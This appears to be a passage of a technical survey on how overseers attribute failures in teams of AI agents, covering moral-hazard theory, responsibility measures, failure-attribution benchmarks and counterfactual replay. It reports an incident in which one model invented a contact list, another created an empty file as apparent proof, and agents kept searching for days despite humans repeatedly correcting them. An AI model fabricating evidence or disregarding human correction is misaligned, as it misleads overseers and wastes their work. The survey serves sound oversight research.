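The overseer needs to see one of the private observations. If the overseer knows agent 1's bit, they can tell whether agent 1 misreported, and then work out from the team's result whether agent 2 did. This also reveals the runs that looked successful because both agents misreported. A random sample of runs is enough to estimate the error rates. In a sample of 1,000, agent 1 would have made about 100 errors if both agents were equally unreliable, about 180 if it made all the errors, and none if agent 2 made them all.

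Even an imperfect check is useful. Suppose both agents misreport 10% of the time, and a third agent, with the same error rate, also reads agent 1's bit. If the team's answer is wrong and the third agent disagrees with agent 1, the probability that agent 1 made the error rises from 50% to 90%. This assumes that the third agent's errors are independent. A copy of agent 1 that always made the same mistakes would never disagree with it, so checking against it would not help identify which agent erred.

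### Paying a team for its total output

Economists studied a similar problem in firms where nobody can see how hard each person works. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers workers who each want high pay and little effort, unlike the agents in team theory, who share one objective.

Suppose two agents choose efforts e₁ and e₂. The team's output is e₁ + e₂, an effort of e costs an agent e²/2, and each agent receives half the output. Agent 1 then maximises

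(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2,

which gives e₁ = 1/2. Agent 2 does the same.

| | Effort of each agent | Output | Total cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Highest surplus | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The agents do too little because each bears the full burden of its own extra effort but receives only half of what it adds. Changing the shares cannot solve this. By Holmstrom's theorem, no rule can make the best effort levels an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its effort alone, if the rule always divides exactly the team's output among the agents.

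*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof that a rule that shares out all of a team's output between two agents cannot get both to make the best efforts. At the best efforts, an agent that lowers output by a small amount ε saves about ε in effort, so the rule has to cut its pay by about ε to deter it. Nobody can tell which agent did less, so the rule has to cut both agents' pay, by about 2ε in total. But the rule must hand out all the remaining output, so total pay falls by only ε. With ten agents, the cuts would have to add up to about 10ε.

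The team can reach full effort if the rule is allowed to withhold some of the output. Suppose each agent receives 0.75 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. If one agent puts in full effort, the other gains 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 by doing the same, and cannot gain anything by doing less. Someone outside the team has to keep the withheld output, and Holmstrom gives this role to the principal, such as the firm's owner.

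This kind of group penalty has drawbacks. Both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither would find it worthwhile to produce an output of 2 alone. And if output depends partly on luck, the rule sometimes punishes agents that did everything right.

Agents that dislike risk are an exception. Rasmusen (1987) showed that a "massacre" contract can get full effort from them while sharing out all the output. If output falls short, the contract penalises every agent except one, chosen at random, who receives what the others lose. The penalties don't change the total paid out, but agents that dislike risk enough will work hard to avoid the gamble.

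### Telling one agent's failings from another's

Group penalties are unnecessary if different agents' failings affect the result in different ways. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) studies players who interact repeatedly and see only a public result that depends partly on chance. Its central condition, pairwise identifiability, is that no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public results as a deviation by another. With some further conditions, sufficiently patient players can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

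The exclusive-or team fails this condition. If one agent's error rate rises from 10% to 20% while the other's stays at 10%, the team's failure rate rises from 18% to 26%, regardless of which agent got worse. Holmstrom's problem arises in the same way when agents' efforts simply add up.

Suppose instead that each run ends with a good answer, a wrong one or a late one. When both agents are careful, 10% of answers are wrong and 10% are late. Carelessness by agent 1 raises the share of wrong answers to 30%, and carelessness by agent 2 raises the share of late ones to 30%. The overseer can transfer five points from agent 1 to agent 2 after every wrong answer, and five points from agent 2 to agent 1 after every late one, so the team's total doesn't change. If both agents are careful, these transfers cancel on average. If only agent 1 is careless, it gives up an average of 1.5 points per run and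 receives 0.5, for a net loss of one point. The same holds for agent 2, so neither agent will be careless if doing so saves it less than one point per run.

A single wrong answer still doesn't prove that agent 1 was careless, since 10% of answers are wrong anyway. But 30 wrong answers in 100 runs would be strong evidence of carelessness. An overseer can therefore make a team easier to manage by arranging the work so that different agents' errors produce different symptoms, even if the overseer can't trace any single failure with certainty.

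### When incentives apply to AI agents

Holmstrom's theorem applies only to agents that weigh rewards against their own effort. The shop's three agents are not paid, and deducting points from B after a failed deployment would not change what B does next unless someone used those points to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. But the engineer still needs to know whose instructions to correct, and the problem of identical evidence remains because it doesn't depend on motives.

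Incentives matter more when a reward shapes behaviour during training. An agent that receives the team's reward but is penalised for its own computing time may learn to leave work to others. Incentives also matter when agents belong to different companies, each of which pays for its own agent's computing and wants a share of the proceeds.

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models agents that respond to rewards in this way. The owner of a team of n agents sees only one signal, the sum of their efforts plus random noise, and the noise grows faster than the team. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus b times the signal. A higher b leads to more effort but makes agents' rewards depend more on noise, for which the owner has to compensate them. For a given team size, the best choice is

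b = q / (1 + r·c·G(n)·σ²),

where q is the value of a unit of output, r measures how much the agents dislike risk, c sets the cost of effort and G(n)·σ² is the variance of the noise.

If the owner can also choose the team's size and G(n) equals n², the best b is always q/2, however noisy the signal is. For example, if σ² quadruples, the owner should cut the team from ten agents to five and keep the rewards the same. Ray also considers a supervising agent that can reduce the noise but needs incentives of its own. For a team of fixed size, this supervisor is most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When there is little noise, an automatic measure is good enough, and when there is a lot, motivating the supervisor is too expensive.

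Ray describes the modelled agents as closer to those in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, than to language models alone. Their dislike of risk represents safety preferences or practical limits, such as an agent shutting down when its budget runs out. The results are theoretical, so before applying them to a particular team, an overseer would have to check that it responds to rewards as the model assumes.

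### Which actions caused a failure

When agents follow fixed rules, the overseer needs to determine which actions caused a particular failure. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies how to do this in a Dec-POMDP.

The simplest test is the "but-for" test used in law, which counts an action as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. At the shop, B's edit and C's deployment both count as causes, because a different choice by either agent would have saved the payments.

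This test has trouble with overdetermination, in which several actions were each enough to produce the outcome. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, describe a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw passes the test alone. Triantafyllou and Radanovic compare the two children to a car's autopilot and the human driver who oversees it.

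An influential definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl allows the test to hold some other actions fixed as they actually happened. This can go wrong when agents react to each other. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the assassin's choice is held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, even though the assassin would have responded to an antidote in the wine by poisoning the water.

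To avoid this, Triantafyllou and colleagues account for the information each agent had when it acted. They look for a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is a cause if the agent that took it would have had the same information in the altered history. Otherwise, the action is only a condition that accompanies the cause. In the example, changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is not a cause.

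### Degrees of responsibility

A measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern assigns degrees of responsibility based on causes. If a smallest set contains k actions, and m of them are causes that a given agent contributed, the agent's degree of responsibility is m/k. If several smallest sets include the agent's actions, its degree is the highest of these values.

For example, suppose two agents approve faulty code at the same time and one approval is enough to release it. Preventing the release would take two changes, so each agent's degree is 1/2. If the release needs both approvals, either agent could have stopped it alone, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees therefore need not add up to 1. At the shop, B and C each have a degree of 1.

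This measure can assign less responsibility to an agent that would have repeated its mistake. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water and succeeds at the first. If the assassin had no backup plan, changing that one action would have saved the victim, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1. If the assassin would otherwise have used the second chance, two actions have to change to save the victim, but only the first poisoning is a cause, so the degree falls to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own accompanying actions out of the count k, which gives a degree of 1 in both cases.

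The choice of definition can matter a lot. In tests with the card game Goofspiel, the agents took 12 actions per game, yet most games had at least 13 causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition. Correcting for the problems that Triantafyllou and colleagues had identified changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

### Dividing blame for poor average results

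An overseer may also want to divide the blame for a team's poor average performance. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) starts from the difference between the team's expected reward and the highest it could achieve. One way to divide this loss is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each agent's blame is the improvement from correcting that agent when the agents are corrected one after another, averaged over all possible orders.

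Suppose two agents earn 10 if both use a new file format, 2 if both use an old one, and nothing if they use different formats. If both use the old format, they earn 8 less than they could. Correcting one agent gains nothing, because its best choice is still to match the other. Correcting the second as well gains 8, because both can then switch to the new format. Each agent is corrected second in half the possible orders, so each receives an average blame of 4. A simpler rule that assigns blame only for what each agent could improve alone would assign none to either.

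The Shapley value is the only method that assigns the whole loss, gives equal blame to agents with equal contributions, and bases each agent's blame only on the improvements that correcting that agent would bring. But it can discourage useful changes. Suppose agent 1 uses the new format and agent 2 uses the old one, so the team earns nothing. Agent 1's blame is then 1 and agent 2's is 9. If agent 1 switches to the old format, the team earns 2 more, but agent 1's blame rises from 1 to 4. An overseer who selected agents for low Shapley blame could therefore end up with worse teams.

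A similar method, the Banzhaf index, can assign more total blame than the loss itself. If three agents vote, and correcting any two of them would recover a loss of 4, the index assigns each agent a blame of 2, for a total of 6. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both problems but leaves part of the loss unassigned.

They also argue that an agent should never receive more blame just because the overseer is unsure what its rule was. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the legal principle that letting guilty people escape is better than punishing an innocent one. An overseer who follows this principle and knows only the exclusive-or team's 18% failure rate cannot blame either agent, because either one might be entirely reliable.

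The Shapley value can also help explain a single failure. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant whose treatment of a patient failed. They estimated an 82% chance that the treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10. About 37 of those percentage points came from how the two would have acted afterwards, and about 45 from the change in the patient's condition. The Shapley value divides the 37 points between the clinician and the assistant. An action can therefore appear decisive partly because the other agents would have responded well to a different one.

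### Why a trace may not settle the question

Assigning blame exactly takes a lot of computation. A trace with 20 actions has about a million sets of actions that the overseer might imagine changing, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Using the Shapley value to divide average blame among 20 agents also involves about a million groups of agents, and the overseer has to find the best rules for each group. When the agents have private observations, finding those rules means solving a Dec-POMDP, which is itself a hard planning problem.

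Triantafyllou and Radanovic developed a search method that approximates degrees of responsibility with a fixed amount of computation. It builds up sets of changes step by step and discards branches that cannot affect the result. In three card games, it almost always did better than random or exhaustive search. But when the trace contained too little information about the chance events in a game, even unlimited computation could fail to give a good approximation.

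Suppose an agent queries one of two servers on each run, and each server fails half the time. If the agent queries server 1 on one run and gets no answer, we can't tell from this whether server 2 would have worked.

| How the servers fail | Chance that server 2 would have worked |
|---|---|
| Always together | 0% |
| Independently | 50% |
| Never together, but one always does | 100% |

Records of which server the agent queried and whether it answered look the same in all three cases, no matter how many runs they cover. Researchers can get an answer by assuming a particular model of how chance works, but Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) warn that the choice of model can strongly affect which actions count as causes. A record of server 2's status at the time would give the answer without that assumption.

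### Three ways attribution fails

In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways an overseer can fail to find the agent that caused an outcome.

| Failure | Meaning | Would better logging solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | The records are incomplete or fragmented | Yes, if someone can record the missing facts |
| Classification | The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to pick out | Only partly |
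| Diffuse causation | Many reasonable actions together caused the harm, and no step was decisive | No |

An error can spread through shared files, as in an incident from mid-2025 that Reid and colleagues describe. Four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and the team searched for it for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have shown that this one had no source. They also recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity in the logs.

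More logging helps only if it records the facts the overseer needs. In the exclusive-or team, the overseer needs one of the original bits, which even a complete record of the messages does not contain. At the shop, the engineer would need the log entries A read as well as the description A wrote.

Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping would solve the classification problem too. This seems too optimistic, since by their own definition the record is already complete. Extra detail, such as the status of the second server, can help establish what would have happened after a different action, but people may still disagree about which step to call decisive.

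Researchers who test attribution methods use several conventions for deciding what caused a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, the convention is to choose the earliest. At the shop, the decisive step would be A's description if including the date would have changed B's edit, and otherwise B's edit. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) assigns the failure to a later agent if that agent was explicitly assigned to catch the error and missed it. If the engineer had told C to check that new code suited the database, C would be responsible. *ASCon* (2026) allows a set of faulty agents and steps, so the answer could include all three agents. An engineer with a perfect trace could reach any of these conclusions, and so has to choose a convention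 before measuring how accurately a method identifies what was responsible.

Diffuse causation is different because no single correction would have prevented the failure. Suppose 20 agents, working separately, each add a useful check to the shop's checkout page. Each check adds half a second to the loading time, which is now ten seconds, and the page fails if loading takes more than five. The engineer has to remove at least ten checks to fix it, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten. The formal measure assigns each agent a responsibility of 1/10, and because the scores are equal, the engineer can't use them to choose which checks to remove. Removing only the eleventh check, which first pushed the page over the limit, would not fix it, because nine more followed.

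According to Reid and colleagues, only the participating agents as a group can be held responsible in such cases. They therefore suggest deciding in advance which people or roles will answer for failures. The engineer could, for example, make one person accountable for the page's total loading time and require every new check to fit within it. That person would answer for a slow page even if all 20 agents had acted reasonably.

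## How well failures are attributed in practice

An engineer who has a complete trace and has chosen a convention still has to read the trace. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to read traces of failed runs. For runs that averaged 33 steps, each expert needed about 31 minutes per run. At that pace, a hundred failed runs would take one person more than a working week. Researchers therefore test whether language models can attribute failures instead.

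### The task and the first scores

A benchmark for failure attribution is a set of failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The decisive step is usually the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the responsible agent is the one that took it. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a model names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. In a run with four agents and 20 steps, a random guess has a 25% chance of naming the right agent and 5% of naming the right step.

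*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark of this kind, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 average about nine steps and come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent put together automatically. The other 58 average about 29 steps and come from Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles and an orchestrator. In the paper's own tests, the best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did not solve the problem. The paper attributes this to the way language models search long histories for errors.

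MAST, a catalogue from the same year, sorts failures into 14 types instead of locating them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that it covers more than 1,600 traces and shows that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models. An overseer can use such a catalogue to decide what to guard against, but not to find the step to fix in a particular run. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), the MAST study also found verification failures in many successful runs. Finding a known type of fault in a failed run therefore doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

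### What newer models can do

Scores on Who&When have risen a great deal. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several recent models on part of it:

| Model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
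| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The exact percentages correspond to 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in step accuracy on the long runs is a single run. Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training. Other recent models do much worse. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, measured a step accuracy of only 12% for Qwen3.8-Max on the long runs.

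A model's activations may also contain information about the failure that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that score each step from a model's internal activations, on runs where the decisive step was already labelled. On short runs, the small model Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time when asked, while a probe of its activations found it 48% of the time. Passing information from the parts of the model that locate the error to the parts that write the answer raised the model's score to 30%. However, the probe, unlike the prompted model, was trained on labelled examples, so it may also have learned where annotators tend to place the decisive step.

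### Full traces and outputs alone

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. An engineer with such a record of the shop's failure would see A's description of the fault, but not the customer logs it was based on. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from these records.

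Its own benchmark, TraceElephant, appeared in April 2026 and directly tests how much the missing inputs matter. It contains 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a coding system whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate agents. Software placed between the agents and their language models saved every request and reply, so the traces include each agent's instructions and the messages and tool results it received. They also include metadata on the team's roles, tools and code.

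In the main test, GPT-4o could browse a trace and open individual steps. It also had the correct answer to the team's task, or the test results for coding tasks. It named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Scores fell when the researchers removed parts of the record:

| What GPT-4o could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
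| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Compared with outputs alone, full traces raised agent accuracy by 22% (12 percentage points) and step accuracy by 76% (13 points). Inputs and metadata also helped more together than separately. This makes sense if a model can only judge whether an agent made a mistake when given both what the agent saw and what its role required.

Even with everything available, GPT-4o named the wrong step in about 70% of runs. On Magentic-One runs, its accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan can look reasonable until later work based on it fails. When GPT-4o wasn't given the correct answer to the task, its overall step accuracy dropped to 26.1%, which is probably closer to what an overseer of real work could expect.

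Newer models have not clearly solved TraceElephant. In Su and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3.8-Max scored 32.4% on attributing failures to the right step, and the highest score, 38.4%, came from a much smaller model trained for the task. Su and colleagues' own system scored 70.8% on agents but only 28.9% on steps. Scores on this benchmark are not always comparable, because some researchers leave out the inputs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), for example, keeps only the outputs so that the runs match the format of Who&When.

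Even a complete text log is sometimes not enough to explain a failure. *Fine-MFA* (2026) examined 270 failures of agents that controlled robots or computer screens, and the annotators needed images as well as text to explain 145 of them.

### When experts disagree

Another explanation for the low scores, proposed by In and colleagues, is that many failures have no single right answer. Their March 2026 benchmark, MP-Bench, consists of 289 runs by CaptainAgent and Magentic-One teams. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently marked every step they thought had led to failure and described what the agent should have done instead.

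When at least one of the three experts marked a step, all three marked it only 16.2% of the time, two marked it 27.8%, and one marked it 56.1%. Disagreement between two experts reached about 60%, partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. If one expert thinks the team should have searched the web first and another thinks it was fine to start by writing code, they will blame different steps.

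In and colleagues then asked each model three times which steps had led to failure, ranked the steps by how often the model chose them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. The score is 1 if the steps that most experts marked come first, in the right order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One runs, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.31. They conclude that models can attribute failures and that earlier benchmarks understated this ability by accepting only one answer.

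The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. MP-Bench changed both the scoring method and the labels, so we can't tell from its higher scores how much of the earlier weakness came from single-answer labels. The experts also had a looser task than the models in the other benchmarks. If one expert marks steps 4 and 9 and another marks only step 4, they disagree about step 9 but may still agree on the earliest decisive error.

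TraceElephant's three annotators had to choose one step under a shared definition, and they agreed more often. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people would rarely pick the same step of a long run by chance, so 0.64 suggests two annotators chose the same step in roughly two thirds of runs. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed.

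Ambiguous labels also can't explain why GPT-4o's step accuracy rose from 17% to 30% with full traces, because the labels were the same in both conditions. But missing information may explain some of the experts' disagreement in MP-Bench. The experts read traces of agents' actions, and when a trace didn't show what an agent had seen, they had to guess whether its choice was reasonable.

The practical advice from In and colleagues holds up better than their explanation. Models from different companies disagreed with one another more than repeated answers from one model did, and combining the different models' answers gave better rankings. The best combination scored 0.50 on Magentic-One runs, compared with 0.44 for the best single model. An overseer can use the combined ranking as a list of steps to inspect, starting with those that several models chose.

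### Failures with a known cause

Researchers can avoid arguments about the cause of a failure by creating the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, from July 2026, took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to a chosen step, inserted an error there and let the agents continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs based on 26 other benchmarks. Everything before the inserted error came from a run that had succeeded, so labelling that error as the cause does not depend on anyone's opinion of the right strategy.

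The highest reported step accuracy is 91.4%, in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The method extracts a language model's internal activations for every step and trains a small network to score them.

| Method | Trained on other runs from Who&When Pro? | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReCast | Yes | 91.4% |
| ASCon | Yes | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging one step at a time | No | 63.6% |

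Jin and colleagues tested all three on the same 1,251 text-only runs. Su and colleagues used a different selection of runs and measured 72.4% for Qwen3.8-Max, which was also not trained on the benchmark.

Naturally occurring failures are much harder to attribute. GPT-5.6 Luna, used the same way, scored 32% on the short runs of Who&When and 19% on the long ones. Part of the difference arises because Who&When has more steps to choose from, since random guessing scored 26% on Who&When Pro but 16% and 6% on the two parts of Who&When. ReCast scored between 27% and 45% on Who&When and TraceElephant, for which Jin and colleagues had to train it on other data. Its 91.4% score therefore probably depends partly on having learned what inserted errors look like.

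The records in Who&When Pro can also reveal which step contains the inserted error. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) report in *BLADE* that Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a ledger of its instructions, which still held the original instruction where Who&When Pro's creators had inserted an error. In 636 of 811 runs, the inserted event was the only one that differed from its ledger entry. A method could therefore score well on the unedited records by finding the mismatch, without analysing the failure. Records from two other systems explicitly identified the inserted turns. Guo and colleagues removed these fields before running their own tests.

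### Auditing the handoffs between agents

In one Who&When run, a program correctly calculated that, of all US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong answer passed through the rest of the run. A record of which steps depend on which would connect all these steps but would not show where the error began. Guo and colleagues designed BLADE to check how each agent used the information it received.

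1. For every step, a model estimates which earlier step it depends on, and also which earlier steps it repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. BLADE selects up to two likely sources for each step. The model compares each source with the decision based on it and with the requirements of the task. It then judges whether the agent used the source faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an earlier error or repaired one.
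3. The model reads the whole run again together with these findings and names the decisive step. It may choose any step, including one with no finding against it.

In the example, the step from the program's result to the misreading should count as a new error, and the later steps as passing it on. The audit raised step accuracy in all four sets of runs in which Guo and colleagues tested its separate contribution:

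| Runs | Whole run only | With dependencies | With dependencies and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 50.0% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, long | 24.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | 78.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN (agents that debate) | 52.6% | 53.9% | 56.6% |

The gains are modest. On the long runs, the full method corrected a net four of 58 cases. But the method is cheap, at an estimated cost of about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs in the study, and it needs neither training nor the correct answer to the task. Checking every possible handoff took four to eight times as many checks and did not help in three of these four sets.

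The audit findings also show why natural failures are harder to attribute. In the Magentic-One runs with an inserted error, 59.5% of the decisions that the audit flagged as introducing an error were the decisive step, compared with only 11.9% in Who&When. Apparently, many of the decisions flagged in natural runs are either small misuses of information that do not decide the outcome or decisions flagged by mistake.

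At the shop, an audit of the messages alone would probably find that B had followed A's description faithfully. To detect that A had dropped the date, BLADE would need the log entries A had read. An overseer who wants to check handoffs therefore has to save what agents receive as well as what they send.

### Running the failure again

Reading a trace can only suggest which step was decisive. Counterfactual replay tests the suggestion by returning the system to an earlier step, correcting the action there and letting the run continue. The engineer could restore the shop's test system to the moment before B's edit, make the code accept both card formats and see whether payments succeed. *AgenTracer* uses such replays, together with inserted errors, to label failed runs automatically. On Who&When, a small model trained on these labels beat much larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18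 points.

Replay improved accuracy less in TraceElephant. GPT-4o proposed up to three suspicious steps, and the researchers reran the system from each one with an instruction to avoid the suspected error. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They watched only the next three steps, not the full run, because they had found that many failures came from the design of the whole system and that correcting one step often did not save the run. The test could therefore show that an agent behaved better in those steps, but not that the suspected step had caused the failure.

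A successful rerun may also be luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a collection of failures in which rerunning the agents without any correction repaired 6.9%. Suppose every rerun of a 20-step trace had this chance of success, and an overseer tried a useless change at each step, rerunning the system once after each change. The chance that at least one change would appear to work is about 76%. To rule out luck, the overseer has to run the original and corrected versions several times each. If the original succeeds in one of 20 reruns and the corrected version in 15, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Even then, the corrected step may not be the earliest cause, because correcting a later agent's step may repair a run that an earlier agent damaged.

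The rerun also has to start from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored them and compared the resulting runs with the live run. A fixed program made the decisions instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored states matched the saved ones byte for byte, and five copies of each state always behaved alike. But the copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

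The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Suppose the live run had already used 40 numbers and the 41st made a database query fail. A restored copy would start again from the first number, so its query might succeed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the position as well, all 24 states matched the live run.

An overseer who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the replay was exact. Comparing final results would not have revealed the problem either, because the program kept retrying failed tools until they worked and its final grade never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences would change a language model's behavior. Among the replay methods they reviewed, including the one behind Who&When Pro, they found none whose rate of agreement with the live run had been measured.

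Language models can also give different replies to identical requests. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to an outside provider, the replies differed in all four comparisons, whereas a model on a server they controlled reproduced its reply in all 34. An overseer who uses an outside provider's model may therefore be unable to replay a run exactly and have to rely on success rates over repeated runs.

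### How much each problem contributes

GPT-4o's errors on TraceElephant can be roughly divided by cause. The model named the wrong step in 83% of runs when given only outputs and in 70% when given full traces, so missing information explains at least 13 percentage points. If two experts working separately choose the same step about two thirds of the time, ambiguity might account for up to about 35 more. This is probably too high, because the same experts settled the final labels through discussion, and each would presumably match those labels more often than they matched one another. That leaves at least 35 points for weak diagnosis, where the trace contained the evidence and experts would mostly agree, but the model still chose the wrong step.

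Two other comparisons suggest that weak diagnosis is a large part of the problem. On Who&When, the best step accuracy rose from 14% in the creators' tests to between 39% and 52% with newer models, even though the records were just as incomplete and the labels still allowed only one answer. Unless the models had memorised answers, the improvement must have come from better diagnosis. On Who&When Pro, where the cause is known, GPT-5.6 Luna missed more than a third of the inserted errors.

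Longer runs are harder to diagnose. On the Magentic-One runs of Who&When Pro, BLADE found the decisive step in 79% of runs with four to seven agent steps but in only 56% of longer ones. Some traces are too long to fit in a model's context, so *SAFARI* gives the diagnosing model tools to search a trace piece by piece.

The division will vary by team. If a team's traces include everything the agents read, using a better model or several models together may improve attribution the most. When many reasonable actions together caused the harm, even a perfect model could not identify one decisive step.

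## Information structures that make the problem tractable

Planning for a team is NEXP-complete when nothing restricts who knows what. Theorists have found restrictions that make it far easier, and an overseer who designs a team can sometimes impose one of them. This may require more sharing, longer contexts or less contact between the agents.

### Knowing what earlier agents knew

An information structure is partially nested if, whenever agent 1's action affects what agent 2 sees, agent 2 also knows everything agent 1 knew when it acted. The control theorists Y.-C. Ho and K.-C. Chu introduced the idea in 1972. They proved that if a partially nested team has a linear system, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, its best joint policy is linear, as in Radner's static teams. *Optimal Two Player LQR State Feedback With Varying Delay* (2014) applies their theorem to two controllers that exchange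 information after varying delays.

Witsenhausen's problem violates the condition because agent 1's move changes agent 2's reading, but agent 2 does not know the initial error x₀. If agent 2 can also see x₀, agent 1 can leave the setting alone (u₁ = 0) and agent 2 can subtract the whole error (u₂ = x₀). The final error is zero and agent 1 has not moved, so the total cost is zero, compared with about 0.167 for the best known rules in the standard case. Both rules are linear, and agent 1 no longer needs to signal anything to agent 2.

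The same reasoning works when the cost can't fall to zero. Agent 2's reading is y = x₀ + u₁ + v, where v is noise. Agent 2 knows x₀ and agent 1's rule, so it can work out u₁ and subtract x₀ and u₁ from the reading, leaving v, which no action can change. Agent 2's information therefore amounts to x₀ and v, whatever rule agent 1 follows. Saldi and colleagues explain that a partially nested team can always be turned into a static team with the same cost function in this way. Radner's theorem then covers the linear case. *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems* (2017) proves that, for one class of linear systems, the planning problem is convex if and only if the information is partially nested.

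Agent 2 has to know x₀ exactly. If it has only a noisy copy, the subtraction leaves a remainder that still depends on agent 1's rule, and nonlinear rules can again outperform linear ones.

In the online shop, partial nestedness would require B to have the customer logs that A read, and C to have everything A and B saw. The amount of information each agent must hold therefore grows along the chain. If ten agents each read 100,000 tokens of their own, the last one has to hold a million. Access rights may also forbid agents from sharing this information.

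Sharing more information can also destroy a partially nested structure. You and Zhang (2026), in *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures*, prove that a team can start out partially nested and, after its agents share additional information, have only nonlinear optimal rules or none. Suppose agent 1 sees a number that agent 2 has to match, and agent 1 also controls a dial whose only direct effect is a penalty to the team equal to the square of its setting. If agent 2 can't see the dial, agent 1 should leave it at zero. If agent 2 can read the exact setting, agent 1 can set the dial to a thousandth of the number and agent 2 can multiply by 1,000. Using a millionth would reduce the penalty, and an even smaller fraction would always reduce it further. But a setting of zero would give agent 2 no information about the number, so no optimal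 rule exists.

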